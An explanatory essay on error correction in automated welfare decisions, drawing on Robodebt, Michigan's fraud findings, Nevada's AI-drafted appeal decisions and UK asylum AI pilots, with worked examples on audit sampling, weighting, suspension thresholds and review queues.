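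The department also avoided a ruling when a woman took her debt to the Federal Court. It chose to recalculate the debt from her actual income instead of letting the test case proceed, according to emails described in InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022). When a former general manager told the commission that the department had considered averaging valid, the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked him why it hadn't wanted the court to say so.

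The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) quotes the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's finding that the department had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions or raising important ones with senior officials. The department's secretary had a legal duty to take relevant decisions into account, but nobody told the secretary about the adverse ones. The commission's *Report* (2023) recommends a system for reviewing and raising tribunal decisions.

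The manager of the appeals branch, who had not read a key ruling, told the commission that 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). No manager could read them all, but someone had to read each decision that went against the department before carrying it out, and that person could have noted the reason in a few minutes.

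The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, 32 months after Carney's first decision. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reports that in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. By then it had raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the royal commission. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

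TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reports the commission's finding that the scheme caused at least three suicides. The scheme cost the government A$565.2 million, according to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, which draws on the commission's report. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the agencies' own costs at A$971 million, before debt settlements and compensation. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to court approval.

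### Comply or appeal

Carney's decision bound the department only in the case before him. Australia replaced the tribunal in October 2024. The new one must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and it can order an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and can send an important case to a senior panel, whose ruling most other members must then consider in similar cases. Kyrou, a judge, believes a tribunal with these powers would have acted against Robodebt by March 2017, though he accepts that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by settling.

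That exception could be important. Services Australia, which now pays welfare benefits, settles 81 percent of the cases that reach a second appeal, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman. The ombudsman found that none of the four agencies it examined focused on learning from settled cases. An agency that settles whenever it expects to lose can keep the strongest evidence that a rule is faulty out of the tribunal's decisions.

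A federal judge considering the Robodebt settlement suggested a simple test: did the government follow the tribunal's decisions or appeal them to a court? It could have prevented the hardship by doing either. An agency may reasonably think a tribunal is wrong, but it then needs a court to decide, and that needn't take years. In a later dispute about how to allocate income between fortnights, the Full Federal Court (Thawley, Hespe and Kennett, 2025) gave judgment less than eleven months after the tribunal's decision.

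### From one reversal to all the cases

Suppose the invented agency's program also averages quarterly wages, and that this caused the 400 wrongful denials among its 2,000 high-confidence denials of people with irregular earnings. Only 33 of those 400 people appeal, and officers reverse 30 of the denials. The agency needs a way to use those 30 reversals to find and correct the other 370 wrongful denials.

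The officer who reverses a decision should record the reason using a fixed set of categories, along with the rule, data source and model version behind the original decision. The agency should record the same information when it settles a case.

| Reason | Example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | An employer filed someone else's wages under the claimant's number | The record, then the employer's other filings |
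| Wrong calculation | The program spread a quarter's wages evenly over 13 weeks | The rule in the program |
| Wrong reading of the law | The agency counted a loan as income | The policy, unless a court upholds it |
| Missing evidence | The claimant first produced a payslip on appeal | The form or notice that should have asked for it |
| Disputed judgment | Officials disagreed about whether two people were a couple | The guidance, if the disagreement keeps recurring |

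"Missing evidence" is a tempting reason to record for a reversal because it seems to blame the claimant. An agency could have put many Robodebt reversals in that category, since recipients had to find payslips to disprove an averaged income figure. Someone outside the team should therefore recode a random sample of reversals.

The agency next has to test whether the reversals share a cause. The 30 matching reason codes are a much better clue than reversal rates, which may not help. If rightly denied people with irregular earnings appeal as often as other rightly denied people, the group's reversal rate is 21 percent, almost the same as the agency's overall 22 percent. An auditor can follow up on the reason codes by reading 100 randomly chosen denials that relied on averaged wages. If their error rate were no higher than that of the agency's other denials, about nine would be wrong. The auditor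 finds about 20, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

Identifying an error of law doesn't require such a sample. If one well-reasoned decision finds that averaging can't lawfully prove a debt, every debt based on averaging is in doubt.

Once the test confirms the fault, the agency should suspend the rule. In this case, the model stops denying claims on the basis of averaged wages, and staff decide those claims instead. That takes about 1,000 hours a year, or 20 a week. The model can still grant claims and deny those that don't depend on the rule.

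The agency then has to find every past decision in which the program used the rule. It should search the stored inputs and model versions, because reason codes exist only for cases that somebody has challenged. If the rule was in use for three years, the search finds 6,000 denials, of which 1,200 are wrong and 90 have already been reversed on appeal. The agency should also look for later decisions that relied on those denials, such as a refused second claim.

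Staff can now reopen the remaining cases without waiting for complaints. Reading 6,000 files takes 3,000 hours and costs $150,000, and paying the 1,110 people who are still owed money costs about $2.2 million. A letter should tell them what the agency got wrong and when they will be paid, and they shouldn't have to fill in a form. If the agency can't establish an old fact, it should decide in the claimant's favour, since it created the need to prove that fact years later. Robodebt did the reverse, asking recipients about earnings from up to five years earlier even though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

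Michigan reopened its fraud findings one by one, while Australia cancelled all the affected debts together. Paying all 6,000 people at the invented agency would cost about $12 million, five times as much as checking the files first, and most of the money would go to people who weren't entitled to it. But if 85 percent of the denials were wrong, as with Michigan's computer-only findings, checking would save only about 14 percent of the cost. Paying everyone without checking might then be better, because people would get their money sooner. Debts that an agency can't prove are an easier case, because cancelling them only ends claims the agency had no right to make.

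The last step is to change the program and test it on old cases with known answers. These have to include cases the old version got right, because a correction can introduce new errors. The new version should then process incoming claims for a few weeks without deciding them, so that staff can compare its answers with their own.

### Agencies that learned from their mistakes

Services Australia took over the work of the department that ran Robodebt. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, it now has a branch that analyses each tribunal decision for wider implications before passing it to the staff who carry it out. The tribunal finalised 10,682 of the agency's cases in the eleven months to May 2024, although not all of them ended in a decision. The number of decisions therefore probably did not stop the old department from noticing the pattern.

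Comcare, which handles federal workers' compensation, meets after each tribunal decision to look for lessons and sends them to its leaders. Of the four agencies, only Comcare consistently tracked everything the ombudsman looked for, including how often the tribunal overturned its decisions and how long cases took. These are sensible procedures, but the ombudsman relied on documents and 14 interviews and didn't measure whether the agencies' first decisions had improved.

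Michigan provides better evidence of results. The unemployment agency's director turned off the automatic decisions after staff warned her about the fraud findings. The agency's review then reversed nearly nine times as many findings as had gone through appeals.

### What goes wrong when a model learns from corrections

Reversals and overrides are useful for finding faults in a model, but on their own they are poor data for retraining it, even if an agency has thousands of them.

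Appeals over-represent people who are more likely to complain. At the hypothetical agency, people with irregular earnings receive 20 percent of the wrongful denials but only 8 percent of those that are appealed (33 of 400).

Training on reviewers' decisions can reinforce the model's errors. If reviewers catch only 240 of the 1,200 errors in the least certain files, the other 960 enter the new training data as correct denials. A model trained on these data may make the same errors with more confidence, and the reviewers' agreement will look like evidence that it is right. It is safer to train on decisions by auditors who haven't seen the model's recommendation.

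Retraining also changes which cases people review. If the new version gives high confidence scores to the kinds of claims that the old one scored low, it stops sending them to reviewers, and the agency stops learning whether the high scores are justified.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a language model that either answers a question or sends it to an expert. The system learns the right answer only when it asks the expert. If the model is right 80 percent of the time at a certain level of confidence, there is about a one-in-three chance that its first five reviewed answers at that level will all be right. A system that relied on those five answers alone would estimate the model's accuracy at 100 percent, stop sending such questions to the expert, and never discover that the estimate was wrong.

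Saketos and colleagues address this by assuming the lowest accuracy the evidence still allows. In a run of 50,000 questions, five right answers out of five would count as an accuracy of only about 7 percent, and 100 out of 100 as about 88 percent. The system therefore keeps asking the experts until it has good evidence, while taking the length of their queue into account. They prove that the system's extra loss from having to learn is close to the minimum possible, and they test it on mathematical and medical questions.

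The analysis assumes that experts are always right and that the model's accuracy doesn't change, but a benefits agency can't safely assume either. If employers changed how they reported wages, the model could become less accurate on a group of claims that the system no longer sends to experts, and the agency might not find out. This is another reason to keep reviewing a few random cases from every group.

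### Weighting the cases

Random audit cases can correct the sample because the agency knows how likely it was to choose each one. If a file had a 2 percent chance of review, it stands for 50 files, including 49 that nobody read. Inverse-probability weighting means giving each reviewed case a weight of one divided by its chance of review:

estimated errors = sum of (y ÷ π) over all reviewed cases,

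where y is 1 if the decision was wrong and 0 if it was right, and π is the chance of review.

Suppose the invented agency reviews a random half of its 5,000 least certain denials and a random 2 percent of the other 15,000, and finds every error in the files it reads.

| | Denials | Chance of review | Files read | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least certain | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 600 | 2 | 1,200 |
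| Confident | 15,000 | 2% | 300 | 16 | 50 | 800 |
| All | 20,000 | | 2,800 | 616 | | 2,000 |

With weights, the agency gets the true share of its denials that were wrong, 10 percent, instead of the unweighted 22 percent (616 of 2,800). It can use the same weights in training, so that a mistake on a confident denial counts 25 times as much as one on an uncertain denial.

The estimate of 800 is based on 16 files, so finding four more errors would raise it by 200. The margin of error for the total is about 390 in either direction. Reading 1,200 confident denials instead of 300 would roughly halve that margin but take another 450 hours. A few heavily weighted files can also have too much influence in training, so developers sometimes cap the weights and accept a slightly biased result.

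Weighting can't help if a group's files have no chance of being reviewed, because no reviewed file represents that group. It also can't correct a reviewer's wrong answer.

It also works badly for appeals, because the agency doesn't choose who appeals. At the invented agency, one denied claimant in ten appeals, so the agency might give each appeal a weight of ten. The 400 appeals from wrongly denied people would then count as 4,000 wrongful denials, twice the true number. The estimate is too high because wrongly denied people are more likely to appeal than other denied claimants, and the agency can't work out how much more likely without an audit.

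### Setting a suspension rule in advance

Before any results come in, officials should agree on what they will measure, how many cases they will check, what result will lead them to suspend the model, and who will enforce the suspension. If they wait for bad results before deciding how many errors are too many, they will probably find reasons to keep using the model.

Suppose the invented agency has an auditor read 100 random denials a month, which takes 50 hours. About ten are wrong in a normal month, and the agency wants to know quickly if the error rate doubles. The table shows how three thresholds would perform.

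| Suspend if the auditor finds | False alarms | Chance of detecting a doubled error rate each month | Average number of monthly samples before detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or more errors | One every 14 months | 92% | 1.1 |
| 18 or more errors | One every 8 years | 73% | 1.4 |
| 20 or more errors | One every 42 years | 54% | 1.9 |

A lower threshold detects a fault sooner but causes more false alarms. Each false alarm costs about $42,000 if it makes staff decide a month's denials themselves. A month of doubled errors adds 167 wrongful denials, which cost claimants about $333,000. Of the three thresholds, 18 has the lowest total cost if the error rate doubles once every five years, and 15 has the lowest if it doubles every year.

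A larger sample reduces both problems, though it takes more work. With 200 files a month and a threshold of 31 errors, false alarms would be about as rare as with a threshold of 18 errors in 100 files, and the chance of detecting a doubled error rate would rise from 73 to about 95 percent.

An overall threshold can still miss a fault that affects only a small group. If the error rate among people with irregular earnings doubled from 20 to 40 percent, the overall rate would rise only from 10 to 12 percent. A monthly sample of 100 would then reach 18 errors only about one month in twenty. The agency needs a separate sample and threshold for any group it has reason to worry about.

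Agencies should have to act on legal rulings by a deadline, rather than after a set number of errors. For example, when a tribunal finds a rule unlawful, the agency could have 28 days to appeal or suspend the rule. Under that requirement, the Australian government would have had to act on Carney's first Robodebt decision by early April 2017. *Ombudsman releases scathing report on 'Robodebt 2.0'*, in the left-wing newspaper Green Left, describes a later case in which the ombudsman criticised a delay of more than three years in updating an automated welfare system to reflect a change in the law.

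The person who enforces the suspension shouldn't run the model or depend on the savings it produces. The invented agency could let its outside auditor suspend the model once the count reaches the threshold, and let the head of the agency overrule the auditor only by publishing reasons. If the model's developers dispute some of the errors, a second auditor can check them while the model stays suspended. The corrected model should pass a test on new random cases before it starts denying claims again, since its developers may have fixed the fault only for the cases that exposed it.

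## Choosing how much speed to give up

All of these safeguards take staff time, so people wait longer when staff are busy. The wait itself does harm, and back pay comes too late for someone who has already lost a car. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes how, as appeals in Nevada dragged on during the pandemic, unemployed people became more likely to miss payments on their homes, cars and credit cards.

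More review doesn't always slow payment, though. If the invented agency holds only proposed denials for a reviewer, the people the model would approve don't have to wait. People the model would wrongly deny get their money sooner than they would on appeal, if the reviewer catches the error. People who are rightly denied wait longer for a refusal, which matters if they need it to apply for other help. Speed and accountability conflict when a review holds up payments that would otherwise go out, or when staff receive more cases than they can handle.

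### How a queue grows

The invented agency receives 2,000 appeals a year, or 40 a week over 50 working weeks. Suppose its officers can decide 50 a week. In the simplest model of a queue,

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity and arrivals are in cases per week, and the time covers both the wait and the decision. With 40 arrivals a week, an appeal takes 0.1 week on average, or half a working day. With 49, it takes a whole week. With 55, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by five cases every week and never stops growing.

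A queue forms even when capacity exceeds arrivals, because appeals arrive unevenly and some take much longer than others. Officers can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. The formula assumes random arrivals, widely varying cases and a team that works on one case at a time. It leaves out the time needed to schedule a hearing or obtain a document, so a real appeal would take much longer than half a day. But waiting times rise steeply near full capacity in more realistic models too.

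The agency can estimate what the delay costs claimants. A fifth of the people who appeal were wrongly denied. If each week of waiting costs them $100 in late fees and borrowing, and costs the others nothing, the average cost is $20 per open appeal per week. When the office can decide 50 appeals a week and receives 40, it has four open on average, and the delay costs claimants $80 a week. When it receives 49, it has 49 open on average, and the delay costs $980 a week. Hiring enough staff to decide 55 a week would then cost $500 a week, but it would cut the number of open appeals to about eight and save claimants about $820 a week. An appeals office should therefore keep some spare capacity, even if its managers regard the idle hours as waste.

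### Sending cases to busy reviewers

The deferral rule weighs the expected gain from a review against the reviewer time it takes. When reviewers have a queue, the rule should also count the delay to everyone else in it.

Suppose a reviewing team can read 50 files a week and each week of delay costs $20 per case. Reviewing one of the least certain denials costs $25 in staff time and prevents an average loss of $384. If the team receives 40 files a week, one more file a week raises the weekly cost of delay across all cases by about $11, so the review is well worth doing. If it receives 48, one more raises that cost by $500, and the review does more harm than good unless the agency hires another reviewer.

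Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, criticise earlier research on deferral for treating the cost of an expert as fixed. In their analysis, the best policy sends only the riskier cases to people when the queue is long, and sends more cases when the model becomes less reliable. A recession could require both at once, by bringing in more claims and making them less like the ones the model was trained on. Wang and Rachev show that, beyond a certain point, no rule for choosing cases can maintain safety standards without letting the queue grow indefinitely. The agency then needs more reviewers or a better model.

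Saketos and colleagues similarly find that when a language model can pass questions to an expert, the best policy passes on fewer as the expert's queue grows. In their simulations, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse, except when the expert could answer each question before the next one arrived. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, had studied a related problem on online platforms, where the system also chooses the order in which people review posts. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that tolerates more errors when reviewers are short of time, so that fewer cases reach them.

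That may suit a platform sorting millions of posts, but it is hard to defend in a benefits agency. Two claimants with identical files would get different treatment because one applied in a quiet week. During a recession, when the most people depend on the benefit, a smaller share of them would get a review. It would be fairer to keep the same threshold for review for everyone and add staff, or to pay doubtful claims provisionally when the queue gets too long.

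Even if the agency keeps the bar fixed, busy reviewers may raise it themselves. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, analyse a reviewer who glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error, and checks it properly only if that chance exceeds

θ ÷ (κ × K).

Here θ is the cost of delaying other cases, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the cost of missing one. In an illustrative example, risky drafts become more common, the queue gets longer, and the threshold for checking a draft rises from 11 to 33 percent. The reviewer then approves more of the doubtful drafts without checking them, just when such drafts are more common. She does this because checking one draft carefully delays the others, not because she is lazy or biased. The analysis is theoretical, and real reviewers may behave differently.

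Bartolucci and Vivo also show that AI can shorten the average task and still make people wait longer. In one of their examples, a task takes about an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour to check, but 15 percent of the drafts contain a missed error that later takes over two hours to repair. The average task time falls to 51 minutes, but the occasional long repairs delay the tasks behind them. By their formula, if the team is busy half the time, the average wait before anyone starts a task rises from 33 to 42 minutes. If the team is busy 90 percent of the time, the wait falls from about five hours to three, because the time saved matters more in an overloaded office.

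Missed errors create less work for a benefits agency because it has to revisit a wrongful denial only if the claimant appeals. At the hypothetical agency, reviewing an uncertain denial takes half an hour and saves, on average, less than five minutes of appeal work.

### Combining review, appeals and audits

The invented agency can use all of these tools together. The calculation below rests on the following assumptions, most of them from earlier examples:

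- The model denies 20,000 claims, 2,000 of them wrongly, and 1,200 of those errors are among the 5,000 least certain denials.
- Reviewers spend half an hour on a file, catch 80 percent of the errors and never overturn a correct denial.
- A fifth of the wrongly denied people whom reviewers miss appeal, and so do 1,600 rightly denied people.
- An appeal takes two hours. Officers reverse 90 percent of the wrong denials they see and 5 percent of the correct ones.
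- An auditor then reads 1,000 of the remaining denials, chosen at random, in half an hour each. She finds every error in them, and the agency corrects it.

Reviewing the 5,000 least certain denials corrects 960 errors and leaves 1,040. Appeals correct about 187 of those and the audit corrects about 45, so about 808 wrongly denied people still have no benefit after about 6,600 hours of work. Appeal officers also grant 80 claims that the model correctly denied.

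If half of the remaining 808 errors share one cause, such as the averaging of wages, and the audit reveals it, the agency can reopen every affected case, leaving about 404 errors. Staff might have to read 2,000 files to find these cases, which would take another 1,000 hours.

Reviewing all 20,000 denials and then hearing appeals takes about 13,400 hours and leaves about 328 errors. This result depends heavily on how well reviewers catch errors. The table shows the same calculation with only the catch rate changed, to 20 percent.

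| Design | Errors left if reviewers catch 80% | Hours | Errors left if reviewers catch 20% | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of 5,000 denials, appeals, audit | 808 | 6,600 | 1,369 | 6,900 |
| The same, plus reopening | 404 | 7,600 | 684 | 7,900 |
| Review of all denials, appeals | 328 | 13,400 | 1,312 | 13,800 |
| The same, plus audit and reopening | 155 | 14,900 | 622 | 15,300 |

If reviewers catch 80 percent of errors, moving from the second design to the last costs about $1,460 in staff time for each additional error corrected. That is less than the $2,000 a wrongly denied person loses, so the agency should hire the reviewers. If they catch only 20 percent, each additional correction costs about $6,000, and the agency should improve the reviews before paying for more of them.

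Reviewers could also work faster. At 15 minutes per file, they could read 10,000 denials in the same 2,500 hours. If the additional 5,000 files contained a third of the errors among the confident denials, reviewers would have 1,467 errors to find instead of 1,200. They would correct more than 960 only if they caught more than about 65 percent of them.

These totals don't show when people get their money. A reviewer can correct an error within days, whereas an appeal or an audit may take months. An annual total of hours also doesn't show whether enough staff were available in the busiest week. If the staff hours are similar, both are reasons to review cases before the decision rather than correct errors later.

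### Nevada's unemployment appeals

Nevada is using AI to speed up appeals of decisions about unemployment benefits. An official called a referee holds a hearing and then writes a decision. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* reported in 2024 that writing the decision took three hours on average. A system from Google drafts one in about five minutes from the transcript, the documents and the relevant law, and the referee approves or corrects it.

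State officials reported large gains in speed early on. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the employment department's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said referees needed three to five minutes to check a draft and the backlog was "pretty much caught up now". The state estimated that the process was four times faster. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the department's entry for an award, claimed that turnaround times had fallen by up to 75 percent and that consistency had "significantly improved", but it gave no error rate.

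But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the department was only about to start using the tool, because poor accuracy had delayed it. The earlier figures may therefore describe tests on old appeals. The tool also can't have caused most of the fall in the backlog, which, according to Gizmodo, had already dropped from more than 40,000 cases to fewer than 5,000 by the time the state approved the contract in 2024.

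By 2026 the department expected a referee to spend 10 to 30 minutes checking each draft. A decision that used to take three hours would then take 15 to 35 minutes, but a simple one that used to take 10 minutes would take longer. The hearing, which can last up to five hours, would take as long as before. If an average hearing took two hours, and writing the decision fell from three hours to half an hour, the referee would spend half as much time on each appeal.

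That would still be a large gain, and the state could use part of it for more checking. Suppose the AI doubled an office's capacity from 50 appeals a week to 100. If referees then spent an hour on each draft instead of half an hour, capacity would fall to about 83. With 49 appeals arriving a week, the queue formula gives an average wait of one week before the AI, 0.02 week with half-hour checks, and 0.03 week with hour-long checks. Doubling the checking time would therefore add only about 0.01 week to the average wait.

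The contract requires that nine out of ten of the system's decisions be correct, as judged by state workers. If one draft in ten is wrong, 20 wrong decisions go out in every 1,000 when referees catch 80 percent of the errors, and 80 go out when they catch only 20 percent. To know whether either figure is an improvement, the state would need to measure how often referees are wrong without the tool. In testing, the system sometimes cited the wrong law or overlooked documents, though the department's director says it has fixed both problems.

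Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the time saving "only happens if the review is very cursory". Stanfield answers that the referee was at the hearing and knows what to look for. That is an advantage over a reviewer who has only a file. But a referee who decides 20 appeals a week may not remember each witness, and a fluent draft could replace her memory of what someone said. A mistake about the facts would be hard to correct later, because a Nevada court can't substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's.

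The department plans to investigate whenever a referee rejects a draft, which could reveal faults in the system but also put pressure on referees to approve drafts. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece in The Nevada Independent, warns that a referee who often rejects drafts becomes the bottleneck in a process designed for speed. The department could reduce that pressure by investigating a random sample of approved drafts as well. It could also publish how often referees change a draft and how often later appeals overturn the result, since its speed figures measure neither.

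### Britain's asylum pilots

The UK's Home Office, which decides asylum claims, tested two AI tools in 2024. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that AI summaries cut the time staff took to review interview transcripts by 23 minutes, or 32 percent. The second tool, which searched for information about conditions in applicants' home countries, saved an average of 37 minutes per case. Officials then checked a sample of decisions and found about the same share satisfactory with the tools as without them.

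This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Specialists read every summary before the staff saw it and removed the 9 percent that were inaccurate or incomplete. The trial therefore shows how people decide with pre-checked summaries, and the 23 minutes exclude the specialists' time. The samples were also small. Participants logged 334 cases with the summary tool and 95 without it. Even if officials had checked every case and found a tenth of the decisions faulty, the margin of error for the difference in the share of faulty decisions with and without the tool would have been about seven percentage points.

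The Home Office called for further evaluation before a full rollout. In March 2026, a ministerial answer still described both tools as pilots (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

Saving an hour of work on each decision may also do little for applicants who spend most of the process waiting. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, reported in 2025 that asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average. If the appeal tribunal is the bottleneck, deciding first-instance cases faster will lengthen its queue. The time saved would do more good if officials used it to reduce wrong refusals, each of which can lead to an appeal.

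### Measures for a running system

Speed is easy to count, so managers tend to count it. An agency needs several other measures, and each of them can mislead.

| Measure | What it shows | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Whether reviewers could have read the file | Files left open while nobody reads them |
| Override rate | How often reviewers depart from the model | Whether they were right to do so |
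| Sentinel catch rate | How many planted errors reviewers find | Errors of a kind that nobody planted |
| Reversal rate | How often appeals succeed | Errors that nobody appeals |
| Audited error rate by group | How often decisions are wrong, including unappealed ones | Problems in groups the agency doesn't record, and auditors' own mistakes |
| Time to remedy | How long wrongly denied people wait for their money | People who gave up or are still waiting |

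For example, reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors in the 5,000 least certain denials override the model in 19 percent of those cases. Reviewers who overturned the same number of denials at random would have the same override rate, but they would correct only 230 errors instead of 960 and would grant 730 claims that the model had correctly denied. The agency could tell the two groups apart by testing them on sentinels and control cases.

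Agencies should measure time to remedy from the wrong decision to the payment. If they start counting when they receive the appeal, they leave out the weeks the claimant spent trying to understand the notice. They should also report open cases, which an average of completed cases excludes. If 90 people receive their money after four weeks and another 10 have been waiting for 40 weeks, the average for completed cases is still four weeks.

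A good test result at launch may not last. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes his own research, in which people relied more and more on systems that gave them direct answers. When those systems later made mistakes, people were worse at noticing even obvious ones. He warns that an agency's output can rise while its staff become less vigilant. An agency should therefore repeat its sentinel tests after reviewers have used the model for several months, and especially after a long period without errors.

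The audited error rate and the time to remedy matter most, because they show what happens to claimants. The other measures help explain why those figures change. If review times fall and the sentinel catch rate stays the same, reviewers have probably become more efficient. If both fall, the agency is saving time by missing errors. The agency should report the measures together, so that managers can't advertise faster decisions without showing how accuracy changed.

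### Interim payment and default deadlines

An agency that can't decide quickly can reduce the harm of waiting by paying people in the meantime. Suppose the invented agency's $2,000 benefit consists of 20 weekly payments of $100. The agency could start paying anyone whose appeal has taken more than four weeks. If every appeal took ten weeks, it would pay $1.2 million in interim benefits. The 400 people it had wrongly denied, who were owed the money anyway, would receive $240,000 of this, and the other 1,600 would receive $960,000.

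That is expensive, but the agency could avoid the whole expense by deciding appeals within four weeks. Its appeal officers cost only $200,000 a year, so it would have a strong reason to hire more. The payments would have to come from the agency's own budget, because the agency would lose that reason if a separate benefit fund paid.

The payments start only after a deadline, so people with hopeless cases gain nothing by appealing unless the agency is late. The agency should reclaim the payments from people who lose only if they gave false information, because fear of debt would otherwise deter people with good cases.

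A default deadline goes further, because the claimant wins if the agency hasn't decided by a certain date. Michigan used a default against claimants when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud.

Suppose the invented agency receives 55 appeals a week, can decide 50 before the deadline, and loses the other five by default. It then loses 250 appeals a year and pays out $500,000 in benefits on them. About 50 of those people were entitled to the benefit, so $400,000 goes to people who weren't. Deciding all 250 appeals would have cost $25,000 in staff time. Because defaulting costs the agency so much more than deciding, a legislature that sets such a deadline can be fairly confident that the agency will provide enough staff to meet it.

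But the agency could also meet the deadline by refusing claims without reading them. A two-minute refusal stops the clock just as a two-hour decision does, and on these figures it saves the agency $2,000. Auditors should sample more of the refusals made in the last few days before the deadline, and claimants should be able to take a refusal to an independent body. The agency might also keep asking for new documents to pause the clock, so the rule should allow only one pause, for a fixed time. Claimants can cause delay too, so the days they spend answering a reasonable request for evidence shouldn't count against the agency.

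Letting people win by default when the agency misses a deadline is suitable for a modest cash benefit, where a wrongful grant costs a known amount and a wrongful denial can make someone lose their home. It would be dangerous for a pilot's licence, and unfair for a donated kidney, because another patient would lose it. In those cases, an outside body could instead decide the case at the agency's expense.
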